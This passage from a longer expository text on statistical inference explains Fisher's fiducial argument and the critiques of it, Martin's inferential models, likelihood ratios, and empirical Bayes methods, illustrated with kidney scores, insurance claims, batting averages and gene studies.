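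He published his alternative in 1930, again using a correlation as the example. Suppose four pairs of measurements have a correlation of 0.99. If the true correlation were 0.765, a sample of four pairs would show 0.99 or more only 5% of the time, and if it were lower, even less often. Fisher concluded that the true correlation had a probability of 1 in 20 of being below 0.765. Repeating the calculation for every percentage gives a whole distribution. If F(r; φ) is the probability of a sample correlation of r or less when the true correlation is φ, then

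fiducial probability that the true correlation is at most φ = 1 − F(r; φ).

Neyman's interval for the 22 students' marks, 0.164 to 0.717, comes from the same calculation. The fiducial distribution has 5% of its probability below the interval and 5% above it. Neyman, however, used the 90% only to describe how often such intervals contain the true value.

Fisher knew that a Bayesian could get a different answer. In his illustration, someone picks populations at random, takes four pairs from each, and keeps only the samples with a correlation of exactly 0.99. In 10% of these, the true correlation is below 0.765. If someone instead calculates the lower limit for *every* sample, whatever its correlation, the true value falls below the limit in 5% of cases. Fisher correctly saw no contradiction between these statements. But a person whose sample has a correlation of 0.99 would want the 10% figure,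 because it describes samples like theirs.

### The step that fails

The argument is easiest to follow for a normal mean. Kadane sets it out in four lines in his textbook chapter *Exploration of Old Ideas* (2020). Let θ be the kidney donor's true score, and let X be his result on the short test, which has a standard error of 1:

1. X ~ N(θ, 1)
2. X − θ ~ N(0, 1)
3. θ − X ~ N(0, 1)
4. θ ~ N(X, 1)

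In the first line, results scatter around the true score θ with a standard deviation of 1. Subtracting θ gives the distribution of the test's error, which is symmetrical around zero, so reversing the sign doesn't change it. The last line adds X to both sides. The donor scored 0.54, so his true score appears to have the distribution N(0.54, 1), even though the derivation uses no prior.

The mistake is hard to see because the symbol "~" doesn't show what is fixed. The first three lines describe what happens when a person with a fixed true score takes the test many times, but the last line fixes the result and lets the true score vary. Kadane therefore writes out what is fixed in each line. θ − X | θ ~ N(0, 1) follows from X | θ ~ N(θ, 1), but θ | X ~ N(X, 1) does not.

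Dawid (2020), in *Fiducial inference then and now*, describes the same step as a swap in which Fisher treated the error as independent of the *observed* score, although the probability model makes it independent of the *true* score. The donor example shows why this is wrong. If true scores at his age follow N(−1.46, 2²), the posterior mean for someone who scores 0.54 is 0.14. The error therefore averages 0.40 among people who score 0.54, although it averages zero among people with any given true score, because a result well above the line is usually partly due to luck. Since X is θ plus the error, the covariance between X and the error equals the error's variance, which is 1. If the two were independent, it would be zero.

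The swap works only with a flat prior, which makes good and bad luck equally likely whatever the observed score. Dennis Lindley proved in 1958 that, in problems with one unknown, a fiducial distribution is a Bayesian posterior only under two conditions. The data must measure the unknown, possibly after a change of scale, with an error that doesn't depend on the unknown's value, and the prior must be flat on that scale. For a normal mean, Fisher's argument therefore has the faults of a flat prior. If a trial has a p-value of 0.05, the fiducial probability that its estimate has the right sign is 97.5%, whereas the Cochrane trials suggest 93%.

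Fisher at first thought his argument held even when a prior was known. He later restricted it to cases with no prior information, which rules out the donor, because the fitted line is prior information about his score. In 1956 he also argued that a fiducial probability is justified if nobody can pick out a subset of samples in which the error rate is different. He believed standard intervals for a normal mean with unknown spread met this condition, but Robert Buehler and Alan Feddersen showed in 1963 that they do not. With two measurements, the range between them contains the true mean half the time. But among samples in which the gap between the measurements is large enough compared with their average, the range contains the mean more than half the time, whatever the true mean and spread are.

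Zabell calls the fiducial argument Fisher's "one great failure", but some statisticians are still trying to repair it. *Analogy making as the basis of statistical inference* (2025) proposes analogy as the foundation of inference and draws on R. J. Bowater's revised version of the argument, "organic fiducial inference". The last line of Fisher's argument can fairly be described as an analogy, because it assumes that an error already made resembles one not yet drawn. In the donor's case, the volunteers' scores are evidence that the two errors are not much alike.

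### Confidence distributions

Fisher's calculation is still useful without its last line. A *confidence distribution* is a curve that gives the one-sided confidence limit at every level, so a reader can take a confidence interval of any level from it.

Fisher illustrated such limits with Charles Darwin's measurements of 15 pairs of plants, using a method that his colleague E. J. Maskell had suggested. The cross-fertilized plants were taller than their self-fertilized partners by an average of 20.93 eighths of an inch, with a standard error of 9.75. Because the spread of the differences is unknown, the error in the average divided by its estimated standard error follows Student's t-distribution, which has slightly heavier tails than the normal. The 95% interval runs from 0.03 to 41.83, and the 50% interval from about 14.2 to 27.7.

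On this curve, 2.5% of the area lies below 0.03, which means that the method sets its lower limit too high in 2.5% of experiments. Someone who reads the 2.5% as the probability that Darwin's true difference was below 0.03 is again making the claim in Fisher's fourth line.

### Generalized fiducial inference

Others still treat Fisher's distribution as a distribution for the unknown quantity, but judge it by how often its intervals contain the true value. In 1998, Efron suggested that the fiducial argument, which he called Fisher's biggest blunder, might become a success in the next century. *Generalized fiducial inference* is one of the main attempts to make it succeed. *Discussion of "On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle"* (2014) dates the revival of interest to the mid-2000s and says the aim is to make meaningful probability statements without subjective prior information.

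The method starts with an equation that expresses the data in terms of the unknown and a random error. For the donor, the equation is 0.54 = θ + error. A computer draws a new error from N(0, 1), solves for θ, and repeats this thousands of times. The solutions follow N(0.54, 1), as in Fisher's argument, but the procedure can also handle problems for which Fisher never gave a general rule.

It does not remove every choice. Dawid shows that two equations can give the data the same probabilities but lead to different distributions for the unknown. Sometimes the equation also has more than one solution. For example, the doctor has seen three pairs of twins, one of them identical. Each pair is assigned a random number between 0 and 1, and is identical if its number is below p. Exactly one number was below p, so p lies between the lowest number and the second lowest, which are 1/4 and 1/2 on average.

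Each simulation therefore gives a range for p. Putting the average lower and upper ends of this range into the formula for the expectant couple gives a probability of identical boys between 40% and 67%. To get one answer, the statistician has to choose a point in each range. Choosing an end by coin toss gives 55%, the same as Jeffreys' prior, while a flat prior gives 57%. The choice has little effect here, but it is as hard to justify as the choice between those two priors.

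### False confidence

In *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference*, Martin (2016) argues that any method that ends with an ordinary probability distribution has a deeper problem. His example is two satellites that may collide. Analysts estimate the two-dimensional separation between the satellites as they pass each other, with normally distributed errors. Either a flat prior or the fiducial argument then gives a normal distribution for the true separation, centred on the estimate.

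Suppose the satellites collide if their centres pass within 20 metres of each other, and the error has the same standard deviation σ in both directions. The probability of a collision is highest when the estimated separation is zero, where it equals 1 − exp(−20²/2σ²).

| Standard deviation of the error | Highest possible probability of a collision |
|---|---|
| 10 metres | 86% |
| 100 metres | 2% |
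| 1,000 metres | 0.02% |

If the measurements have an error of 100 metres, the analysts will always report at least a 98% probability that the satellites are safe, even when they are heading straight for each other. Larger errors make the satellites look even safer, so acting at a lower probability of collision doesn't solve the problem. An operator who moves a satellite whenever that probability exceeds 1 in 1,000 would never move one if the error were 1,000 metres.

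Martin calls this *false confidence*, which means that a method tends to give high probability to a particular false hypothesis. He argues that every method whose probabilities add up to 1 does this for some false hypotheses. A region around the true value can be so small that a smooth distribution gives it almost no probability. The hypothesis that the true value lies outside this region is false, but it gets nearly all the probability.

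A Bayesian with real frequencies has a good answer to this criticism. If one in 10,000 recorded close approaches ended in a collision, a high probability of safety is correct for most approaches, and a posterior based on those records will be right on average. It will still give a high probability of safety to a few satellites that go on to collide, but any method that relies on imprecise measurements must either do that or raise many false alarms. Martin agrees that people should use genuine prior information when they have it. His criticism is strongest against flat priors and fiducial distributions, where the 98% is not based on any record of past approaches.

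### Inferential models

Martin uses the term *inferential model* for any rule that turns data into degrees of belief. The models he recommends avoid false confidence by letting the beliefs in a hypothesis and in its opposite add up to less than 1. If the data provide little evidence about a question, both beliefs can be small.

For the donor, the fiducial argument treats the test's error as a new draw Z from N(0, 1). Martin's approach can use the weaker assumption that the error is at most |Z| in either direction. The true score then lies between 0.54 − |Z| and 0.54 + |Z|. The belief in a hypothesis is the probability that it holds throughout this interval. The belief that the true score is above zero is therefore 41%, the probability that |Z| is below 0.54. The belief that it is below zero is 0%, because the interval always contains 0.54.

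| | True score above zero | True score zero or below | Uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiducial argument | 71% | 29% | 0% |
| Inferential model | 41% | 0% | 59% |

The uncommitted 59% is also the two-sided p-value for a true score of exactly zero, so in simple problems like this one, the method is partly a new way to read p-values. *A possibility-theoretic solution to Basu's Bayesian–frequentist via media* (2023) looks for a middle way between the Bayesian and frequentist approaches using the related theory of *possibility*, in which a hypothesis is as possible as the most possible value it contains.

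Martin calls a model *valid* if it seldom gives strong support to a false hypothesis. For every false hypothesis A and every α between 0 and 1,

P(belief in A is at least 1 − α) ≤ α.

If two satellites are on course to collide, the belief that they are safe reaches 95% in at most 5% of cases. With an error of 100 metres and an estimated separation of 50 metres, the same kind of model gives a 4% belief that they will miss each other and a 0% belief that they will collide. This describes such poor data better than saying that the satellites are 98% safe.

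However, the model is less useful for making decisions. An operator who insisted on a 95% belief in safety would have to move a satellite unless the estimated separation was more than 265 metres, and most of those moves would waste fuel. The donor's beliefs also leave a wide gap between buying and selling prices. Someone who bet according to them would pay up to 41 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the donor's true score was above zero, but would not sell it for less than $1. No bookmaker could make a Dutch book against these prices, but they don't help someone who must accept or refuse an offer of 60 cents.

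### Reporting only the likelihood ratio

Another way to avoid a prior is to compute the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule without multiplying it by prior odds. The American statistician Richard Royall argued in *Statistical Evidence* (1997) that this ratio measures how strongly data support one hypothesis over another, which he distinguished from the questions of what to believe and what to do. He considered a ratio of 8 fairly strong evidence and 32 strong evidence.

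The couple's scan suits this approach well. The technician could report a ratio of 2 and leave the prior odds to the parents. Japanese and Yoruba couples could accept the same ratio and combine it with the birth rates of their own populations. As in Savage's urn example, the ratio is also hard to misuse when both hypotheses are definite.

It works because "identical" and "fraternal" each give the scan an exact probability. Kadane calls a hypothesis *simple* if it specifies one value of the unknown and *composite* if it covers more. When Joan identified nine of ten cups of tea correctly, the hypothesis that she was guessing was simple, with a success rate of 50%. The hypothesis that she could taste the difference was composite, because it didn't specify how often she would be right:

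| Assumed success rate | Likelihood ratio against guessing |
|---|---|
| 60% | 4 |
| 75% | 19 |
| 90% | 40 |
| 99% | 9 |

The earlier figure of 18.5 came from spreading Joan's success rate evenly between 50% and 100%. Someone who thought even a real taster would be right at most 60% of the time, and spread the rate evenly between 50% and 60%, would get only 2.3. Both figures are averages over a prior for her success rate, so the likelihood ratio for a composite hypothesis needs a prior.

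One alternative is to use the rate that fits best, which gives a ratio of 40. But if a rate of 50% is included as the limiting case, this ratio can't fall below 1, so it can never favour guessing. If Joan had got five cups right, the ratio would be exactly 1, whereas averaging evenly over rates from 50% to 100% would favour guessing by 2.7 to 1.

The statistician Murray Aitkin proposed another solution, which is to compare hypotheses by the *posterior* distributions of their likelihoods. Gelman and colleagues criticize this approach. In an early version from 1991, Aitkin averaged the likelihood over the posterior instead of the prior. For Joan, this raises the ratio from 18.5 to 28 because it uses the ten cups twice, first to determine which success rates are credible and then as evidence for those rates.

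Royall himself proposed reporting the likelihood of every value as a curve. Joan's curve peaks at 90%, and success rates from about 62% to 99.5% have at least an eighth of the peak's likelihood. Readers can multiply the curve by any prior they like, so they lose no information when there is a single unknown. The bivariate model for the students' marks has five unknowns, so its likelihood is a surface over five dimensions, and few readers have a prior for all five together.

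In a clinical trial, the company and the regulator could agree in advance on two values of the drug's benefit to compare. For the trial with an estimated benefit of 0.6 and a standard error of 0.3, the likelihood ratio for a benefit of 0.4 over no benefit is 5.9. If the company could choose the value after seeing the results, it would pick 0.6 and report a ratio of 7.4. Fixing the values beforehand prevents this, but the ratio leaves out the possibility that the drug has a small benefit, such as 0.1.

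### The missing experience of others

None of these methods provides information from other cases. The donor's fiducial distribution, N(0.54, 1), does not use the volunteers' scores, which would lower the estimate to 0.14. If he had not taken the short test, there would be no fiducial distribution for his score, but the line through the volunteers' scores would still give an estimate of −1.46. A statistician could build a confidence distribution from that line, but the information from the volunteers would then come from the line, not from the confidence method.

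Readers of a likelihood ratio can include other people's experience in their prior odds, but they have to find it themselves. Martin likewise says that inferential models can incorporate prior information, which someone must still supply. These methods therefore meet only half of Efron's aim, because they avoid subjective priors but don't show how to use the experience of others. Empirical Bayes tries to do both by estimating the prior from the other cases.

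## Priors estimated from many similar cases

In one year, 7,840 of a European car insurer's 9,461 customers made no claims. To set premiums, the company needs to forecast how many claims each customer will make next year. A customer's own record is weak evidence, because a driver with no accidents this year may still have one later. The other customers' records are indirect evidence about that driver, and there are enough of them to estimate a prior without relying on anyone's opinion. In the 1950s the American statistician Herbert Robbins developed a general theory of such estimates and named it *empirical Bayes*.

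### Robbins' formula

Suppose each customer has a true claim rate θ, the average number of claims per year they would make in the long run. The number of claims x in a single year then varies by chance. The usual model for such counts is the *Poisson distribution*:

P(x | θ) = e^(−θ) θ^x / x!

Multiplying this by θ gives (x + 1) × P(x + 1 | θ). By Bayes' rule, the expected rate of a customer with x claims is the average of θ × P(x | θ) over the prior, divided by the average of P(x | θ). The second average is simply f(x), the share of all customers who make x claims. The first is (x + 1) × f(x + 1), so

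E[θ | x] = (x + 1) × f(x + 1) / f(x).

The prior no longer appears in the formula, so the company only has to count customers. For each customer with no claims, the forecast is 1 × 1,317/7,840, or 0.168 claims next year.

| Claims this year | Customers | Forecast from Robbins' formula | Forecast with a gamma prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,840 | 0.168 | 0.164 |
| 1 | 1,317 | 0.363 | 0.398 |
| 2 | 239 | 0.527 | 0.633 |
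| 3 | 42 | 1.33 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 14 | 1.43 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 4 | 6.00 | 1.34 |
| 6 | 4 | 1.75 | 1.57 |

The formula becomes erratic when there are few customers to count. It forecasts 6 claims for people who made five this year, but fewer than 2 for people who made six. The forecasts in the last column avoid this by using a prior from the *gamma distribution*, a family of curves for positive numbers. The curve is chosen to make the observed counts most probable. The resulting forecasts are the same as if the company had already watched each driver for about 3.3 years and seen 0.7 of a claim per driver in that time. The gamma shape is a mathematical convenience, but the customers' records determine how much weight the prior gets.

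Ronald Fisher had used similar reasoning during the Second World War. The naturalist Alexander Corbet had trapped butterflies in Malaya for two years and caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times and so on. He asked how many new species he would catch in another year, which can be estimated from these counts even though he had never seen the new species. If a species turns up θ times in two years on average, the probability that it escapes the first two years but appears in a further period t times as long is e^(−θ)(1 − e^(−θt)). Expanding this as a series and adding over all species gives an expected 118t − 74t² + 44t³ − … new species. For one more year, t = 1/2 and the estimate is about 45, with a standard error of about 11.

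### Eighteen batters

Empirical Bayes can also work with far fewer cases. Early in the 1970 baseball season, the statistician Carl Morris collected the batting averages (hits divided by tries) of the 18 major-league players who had batted exactly 45 times. He wanted to predict each player's average over the rest of the season, about 370 tries.

Suppose the players' true averages μᵢ follow N(M, A), and each observed average xᵢ scatters normally around μᵢ with variance s². The earlier shrinkage formula, M + B(xᵢ − M) with B = A/(A + s²), requires M and A. Morris didn't know them, but he could estimate both from the observed averages. Since ability and luck both spread the averages out, xᵢ ~ N(M, A + s²) across players, so the grand average, 0.265, estimates M. With 45 tries per player, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of √(0.265 × 0.735/45), or 0.066. The observed standard deviation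 was 0.070, so most of the differences between the observed averages were probably due to luck.

The *James–Stein estimator* replaces B with an estimate from the N observed averages:

B̂ = 1 − (N − 3)s²/S, where S = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)².

For the batters, S is 0.0824, so B̂ is 1 − 15 × 0.00433/0.0824, or about 0.21. Each player's estimate is therefore about a fifth as far from the grand average as his own batting average is.

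| Player | First 45 tries | James–Stein estimate | Rest of the season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roberto Clemente | 0.400 | 0.294 | 0.346 |
| Frank Robinson | 0.378 | 0.289 | 0.298 |
| Jay Johnstone | 0.333 | 0.280 | 0.222 |
| Bert Campaneris | 0.200 | 0.252 | 0.286 |
| Thurman Munson | 0.178 | 0.247 | 0.316 |
| Max Alvis | 0.156 | 0.242 | 0.200 |

*Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* lists all 18 players. The James–Stein estimates had 28% of the total squared error of the early averages. Most of this improvement came from the grand average, since predicting 0.265 for everyone would have left about 32% of the error. *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) applied the same approach to rates of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection.

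### Why the theorem needs no prior

The James–Stein estimator can be justified without assuming that batting ability follows a normal distribution. In 1961 Charles Stein and his student Willard James proved that if at least four observations scatter normally and independently around their true values with the same known variance, the estimator has a smaller expected total squared error than the observations themselves. (The version that shrinks towards a fixed point instead of the grand average needs only three.) The theorem holds for every possible set of true values, and the expectation averages only over luck in the observations, so the result does not depend on a prior.

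The version that shrinks towards zero shows where the gain comes from. If the observations have variance 1 and S is the sum of their squares, the expected total squared error is

N − E[(N − 2)²/S],

compared with N for the observations themselves. The term being subtracted is always positive. It is large when the true values are near zero, because S is then small, and it almost vanishes when they are far away. A poor choice of the point to shrink towards therefore loses most of the benefit, but it does not make the expected total worse than using no shrinkage.

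Statisticians called this result Stein's paradox, because Clemente's hits raise the estimate for Munson even though neither player's batting affects the other's. The other averages are useful because they show how much batters usually differ. Nobody could tell from Munson's 0.178 alone whether he was unlucky or a weak batter.

Estimating the prior adds some error compared with knowing it. Under the normal model, the expected total error in units of s² is NB + 3(1 − B), which is 6.2 for 18 players and B = 0.21. Someone who knew M and A would have an expected error of 3.8, and someone who used the raw averages would have 18.

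Hull and Kolesár (2026), in *Shrink Responsibly*, extend the argument to cases measured with different precision. They estimate how much each school in a North Carolina district raises its pupils' test scores. A superintendent cares about those particular schools, not an imaginary population they came from, so the prior can just describe how the schools' true effects are spread out. With a normal prior, shrinkage reduces the average squared error as long as the exceptional schools do not tend to be the imprecisely measured ones. Hull and Kolesár estimate reductions of 24% for elementary schools and 55% for middle schools, where a few very noisy estimates caused much of the original error.

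### Forty-nine genes

Some studies try to find which of thousands of cases show any effect. In a study of prostate cancer that Efron describes, researchers measured the activity of 6,033 genes in 52 patients and 50 healthy men. For each gene, they expressed the difference between the two groups as a z-value, which would follow N(0, 1) if the gene behaved the same way in both. Forty-nine genes had z-values above 3.0.

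If no gene had anything to do with the disease, chance would put about 0.135% of them above 3.0, or 8.14 genes. So roughly 8 of the 49, or one in six, are probably false alarms. This fraction is the estimated *false discovery rate*:

false discovery rate above a cutoff = (false alarms expected above it) / (cases observed above it).

In 1995 Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg turned this ratio into a rule for setting the cutoff. The researcher chooses a tolerable rate q, such as 10%, and lowers the cutoff as far as possible while keeping the ratio at or below q. They proved that if the z-values are independent, the expected share of false discoveries on the resulting list is at most q. Like the James–Stein theorem, this result requires no prior.

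The ratio can also be read as a posterior probability. Suppose a proportion p₀ of all genes have no effect. Let F₀(c) be the share of these genes with z-values above a cutoff c, and F(c) the share of all genes above it. Bayes' rule gives

P(no effect | z above c) = p₀ × F₀(c) / F(c).

F₀(3.0) is 0.00135 under the normal distribution, and F(3.0) is 49/6,033 in the data. When researchers expect few genes to matter, p₀ is close to 1, and setting it to 1 again gives a rate of one in six. The other genes thus provide indirect evidence about each gene on the list. If only 10 genes had exceeded 3.0, the rate would have been 81%, and a gene with the same z-value would probably have been a false alarm.

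Controlling the type I error rate across so many genes is much stricter. Keeping the chance of even one false alarm below about 5% would require a cutoff of about 4.3, which only four genes exceed on the positive side. Efron sees the quick acceptance of false discovery rates as a sign that statisticians are willing to use indirect evidence.

The one-in-six figure is an average over the list. A gene with a z-value just above 3.0 is more likely to be a false alarm than one near 5. The *local* false discovery rate accounts for this by applying Bayes' rule to the exact z-value. Efron used local rates and found that the prostate study had little power. Most of the genes that matter have unremarkable z-values, so any list that included them would also include many genes that don't matter.

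### Gene 610 and selection bias

Gene 610 had the largest z-value in the study, 5.29. Its true effect is probably large, but chance probably also raised its z-value, and without that another gene might have ranked first. The largest of thousands of results tends to be larger than the true effect behind it, which is an example of *selection bias*.

*Tweedie's formula* offers a correction. Robbins first reported it in 1956, according to *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011). If each z-value scatters around its true effect μ with variance 1, and f is the density of z-values across all genes, then

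E[μ | z] = z + f′(z)/f(z).

The density f(z) is the average of the bell curve φ(z − μ) over the prior. Differentiating φ(z − μ) with respect to z multiplies it by μ − z, so f′(z)/f(z) is the posterior average of μ − z. Adding z gives the formula for the posterior average of μ. As with Robbins' formula for counts, we don't need to know the prior, because we can estimate f from the observed z-values.

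Efron drew a smooth curve through the histogram of all 6,033 z-values and applied the formula. For the gene with a z-value of 5.29, the correction is −1.18, which gives an estimated effect of 4.11. In his 2012 lecture, Efron gave 4.07 for the same gene. Most genes have z-values between −2 and 2, and their estimates are close to zero. If f were a bell curve, every z-value would shrink by the same fraction, as in the James–Stein estimator. With the actual curve, the fraction differs between the two ends, so a z-value of 4.47 shrinks to 3.24, but one of −4.42 shrinks only to −3.57.

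With a correct prior, Bayes' rule needs no correction for selection. If the average true effect among all genes with z-values of 5.29 is 4.11, then 4.11 is the best estimate for gene 610, whether someone chose it in advance or noticed it because it had the largest z-value. Efron compares a prior to an infinite supply of relevant past cases, which outweighs any selection in the current study. But the prostate study had only 6,033 cases from which to estimate a prior, and hardly any had z-values near 5.29. In 2010 Efron did not know how well an estimated prior protects against selection bias.

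### When the other cases mislead

The James–Stein theorem guarantees a smaller expected *total* error, but errors for unusual cases can still be large. Baseball fans knew that Clemente was an unusually good hitter because he had led the league in batting over several previous seasons. In 1,000 simulated seasons with 90 tries per player, every James–Stein estimate for him fell below his true average of 0.346, and his typical error rose from 0.049 to 0.077. Estimates also became less accurate for three other players with very high or very low true averages, but improved for the remaining 14.

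According to Hull and Kolesár, if the prior has the right mean and variance, shrinkage increases the expected squared error for a case whose true value is more than √(2 + s²/A) standard deviations from the mean. This threshold is about 2.3 after 45 tries and 1.9 after 90. Clemente was about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, if we take the rest-of-season averages as the truth. Shrinkage after 45 tries therefore made little difference to his expected error, and the two estimates were almost equally wrong, by 0.054 and 0.052. Because the threshold falls as a player's own record grows, shrinking towards the group becomes harder to justify for a star.

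One compromise is to keep each estimate within one standard error of the player's own average. Clemente's estimate would then be 0.334 instead of 0.294. This limit reduces the total improvement for the 18 players by only about 10%.

Efron's next example is about which cases to analyze together. Researchers scanned the brains of six children with dyslexia and six without, and compared them at 15,443 points. With a false discovery rate of 10%, an analysis of the whole brain gives 198 findings, with a z-value cutoff of 3.02. An analysis of the front half alone gives 281, with a cutoff of 2.69, and an analysis of the back half gives none. A point in the front with a z-value of 2.8 therefore counts as a finding only if the researchers analyze the front separately.

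The division into halves had no scientific basis. Most of the 281 findings also came from one band of the brain where z-values were generally high, even at the lower end. Something other than dyslexia may have raised them all. Efron considered subtracting the local average before looking for findings, but did not claim to know which analysis was right.

The earlier comparison of 7,128 genes in two types of leukaemia raised a different problem. The textbook assumption is that the z-values of unaffected genes follow N(0, 1), but the centre of this histogram was much wider, so Efron fitted N(0.09, 1.68²) instead. The textbook curve predicts about 10 unaffected genes with z-values above 3, while the wider one predicts about 276. Switching to the wider curve lowers the estimated share of genes that differ between the two diseases from 35%, or around 2,500 genes, to 7%. The p-value of gene 136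 would rise from 0.0036 to roughly 0.08.

There is good reason to doubt the textbook curve, because patients weren't randomly assigned to a type of leukaemia. The two groups could also differ in age, sex or general health, and such differences could spread out the z-values of genes unrelated to the type of disease. But the wider curve assumes that nearly all the genes in the middle of the histogram are unaffected. If the two diseases involved small differences in thousands of genes, those differences would widen the fitted curve and so be hidden.

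### Using what distinguishes the cases

The reference class problem arises again, because someone has to decide which batters, genes or parts of the brain to compare. Letting the prior depend on what is already known about each case partly solves it. For instance, taking Clemente's previous seasons into account could have raised the average towards which his estimate shrank.

The kidney volunteers show how this works with a fitted line. The only volunteer aged 55 scored −0.01, which is 1.45 above the line's value of −1.46 at that age. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* gives the sum of squared deviations from the line as 503 and assumes that each score has a standard error of 1. A version of the James–Stein formula for fitted lines then gives B̂ = 1 − (157 − 4)/503, or about 0.70. The volunteer's estimated score is −1.46 + 0.70 × 1.45, or about −0.45. This estimate uses the other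 volunteers' scores while taking account of age, which ranged from about 20 to 90 in the group.

Even the precision of a measurement can be relevant to the choice of prior. In the middle schools that Hull and Kolesár studied, those with poor results tended to have noisier estimates. A single prior would pull the estimates for these schools too far towards the average, so Hull and Kolesár let the prior's mean and variance change with the standard error.

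Recent work uses other kinds of information. *Beyond Tweedie's Formula* (2026) adjusts the shrinkage for each gene according to features such as its typical activity in control samples. *A Conformalized Empirical Bayes Method for Multiple Testing with Side Information* (2025) uses similar information to search for discoveries, but treats the Bayesian model only as a working model. *Empirical Bayes for Data Integration* (2025) gives the example of a school director who has reports on what affected results in other schools, but not those schools' data. The director can use the reports to shape the prior, and the data from the director's own school then determine how much weight the reports receive.

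The gains can be large when the extra information about each case is relevant. *Bayesian Empirical Bayes* (2025) reports some simulations in which using this information reduced the error to between 10% and 20% of the error from a standard method without it. The simulated data were generated from the extra information, which favoured using it. In a real study, someone still has to decide what to record about each case, and there may be too few cases to show which features matter.

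### The exchange between Gelman, Kass and Efron

Efron's 2010 article drew replies from Andrew Gelman and Robert Kass, among others. Gelman argued that *hierarchical Bayes* had already absorbed empirical Bayes into a coherent theory. A hierarchical model gives the prior's parameters, such as M and A for the batters, a further prior called a *hyperprior*. It averages over their plausible values instead of using a single estimate of each.

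The main benefit is a more realistic account of uncertainty. If the grand average and B̂ were exactly right, Clemente's 95% interval would run from about 0.235 to 0.353. But 17 other players are too few to estimate B precisely. A standard correction for this, which still treats the grand average as known, widens the interval to about 0.20 to 0.39. A hierarchical model with a flat hyperprior on A + s² gives the same correction, so the two approaches can agree closely.

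Gelman thought the baseball example did modern Bayesian work a disservice. His own example was a set of maps showing support for school vouchers by state, income, religion and ethnicity, estimated from a national survey. He added that a hierarchical model reduces the need for special corrections when researchers make many comparisons. Pulling the estimates for two groups towards a common mean shrinks the difference between them, so chance differences are less likely to look significant.

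Gelman was less impressed by false discovery rates, which he called "the latest flavor-of-the-month attempt" to make Savage's omelette without breaking the eggs. He accepted that they can work well if the implicit prior is reasonable, but objected that they divide effects into zero and non-zero. Some genes may have essentially no effect on a disease, but he found it silly to suppose that men and women could have exactly the same voting patterns. In his field, the useful questions are how large a difference is and which direction it goes.

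Kass was wary of formal models for another reason. In a 1983 comment on a hierarchical model that combined evidence about cancer from different species, he had warned of oversimplification and overstated precision. He thought it was sometimes better to use indirect evidence informally, and wanted solid theoretical or empirical knowledge of how the cases were related before applying formal methods. On the brain scans, he doubted that the choice between half the brain and the whole brain was the important question. He said that abstract statistical arguments could not settle it, and that statisticians would have to work with people who understand the anatomy and psychology of dyslexia.

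Kass also remarked that psychologists had been sorting thousands of test results and picking a convenient cutoff long before they learned about false discovery rates, and that the new method mainly gave them a justification. Efron replied that the hard part was knowing where in the list the results stop being interesting, which the psychologists had not known in 1995.

He answered Gelman that modern computing encourages people to choose hyperpriors for mathematical convenience, which may be dangerous. He was more confident in the James–Stein and Benjamini–Hochberg methods, because their theorems hold whatever the prior is. Hayashi (2025) supports his concern, reporting that the choice of prior and hyperprior significantly affects the results. Hayashi uses Tweedie's formula to build a model for large data sets without a hyperprior.

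Efron's theorems do not settle Kass's point, however, because they guarantee acceptable errors over a chosen group of cases, and someone has to choose the group. For the brain scans, the false discovery rule works as intended whether it is applied to the whole brain or to each half separately, but the findings differ. Gelman's models can show how much groups differ, but only for groupings that someone thought to include. Efron himself asked for a theory that would measure how relevant a group's data are to one of its members.

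### How accurate an estimated prior can be

Efron also complained in 2010 that empirical Bayes lacked a theory of how well any method could do. Researchers have since made more progress on such a theory than on relevance. They measure a method's performance by its *regret*, the extra squared error per case that comes from estimating the prior instead of knowing it.

Chen and Wu (2026), in *Sharp regret–Hellinger bounds and optimal rates for Gaussian empirical Bayes*, found how quickly the smallest achievable regret falls when the noise is normal and the true values lie in a bounded range. With n cases, it is proportional to

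(1/n) × (log n / log log n)².

The best earlier guarantee, from 2009, was proportional to (log n)⁵/n. For 6,033 genes, the new expression is about 0.003 and the old one about 8, while the squared error from using each gene's own z-value is 1. These figures omit the constants in both guarantees, so they are only a rough guide, but they show that the old guarantee was of little use for a study of this size. A standard method that chooses the prior that makes the data most probable, without assuming a shape such as the normal curve, comes within a factor of log log n of the best possible rate. For Poisson counts, such as insurance claims, *Function estimation in the empirical Bayes setting* (2026) notes that the upper and lower limits on regret already matched, apart from a constant.

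These results have practical limits. Chen and Wu show that if very large true effects are not rare enough, plain estimates can do much worse. Tweedie's formula divides by f(z), which is close to zero for extreme observations, so a small error in the estimated curve can cause a large error in the answer. Statisticians can prevent this by setting a minimum for the denominator.

Many cases also cannot make up for too little data on each one. The theory above assumes normal noise, but an average of a few measurements is only approximately normal. *Normal approximations in nonparametric empirical Bayes* (2026) gives a bound on the squared regret of about 1/n + 1/J, apart from logarithmic factors, where n is the number of cases and J reflects the number of measurements per case. Adding genes does not reduce the 1/J term, which shrinks only when more patients are measured.

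Regret is an average over all cases, so it does not answer Efron's question about gene 610. If the estimate for the top gene were one unit too high and all the others were perfect, the average squared error over the 6,033 genes would still be less than 0.0002.

### Whose error counts

For the insurance company, empirical Bayes comes very close to what Efron wanted. The forecasts use data from thousands of other drivers, and nobody had to state a belief about claim rates. The company mainly cares about total error, and it can check its forecasts against the next year's claims. It still has to assume a model for each driver's claims, but a frequentist would need one too.

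Someone must still judge which cases to include, and interested parties can dispute that choice just as they can dispute which Cochrane trials to count. Efron asks readers to imagine that the 18 batting averages are cure rates for 18 experimental drugs against a terrible disease. Shrinkage would probably give better estimates overall, but it would lower the estimate for the drug with the highest observed cure rate, the "Clemente of drugs", from 40% to 29.4%. A regulator who has to judge all 18 drugs might accept that, but the company that made the top drug would object, and its patients might too.

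Hull and Kolesár likewise recommend shrinkage for people who make many similar decisions and care about the average result, such as a superintendent comparing all the schools in a district. They recommend the ordinary estimate for someone interested in one particular teacher. But ordinary estimates can be unfair too, because if a district ranks schools by them, schools with noisy results are more likely to land at the top or bottom by luck.

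Drug developers seldom have even 18 similar cases, let alone thousands. With five cases and B = 0.2, the James–Stein estimator would have 68% of the expected error of the raw results, compared with 20% for an estimator based on the known prior.

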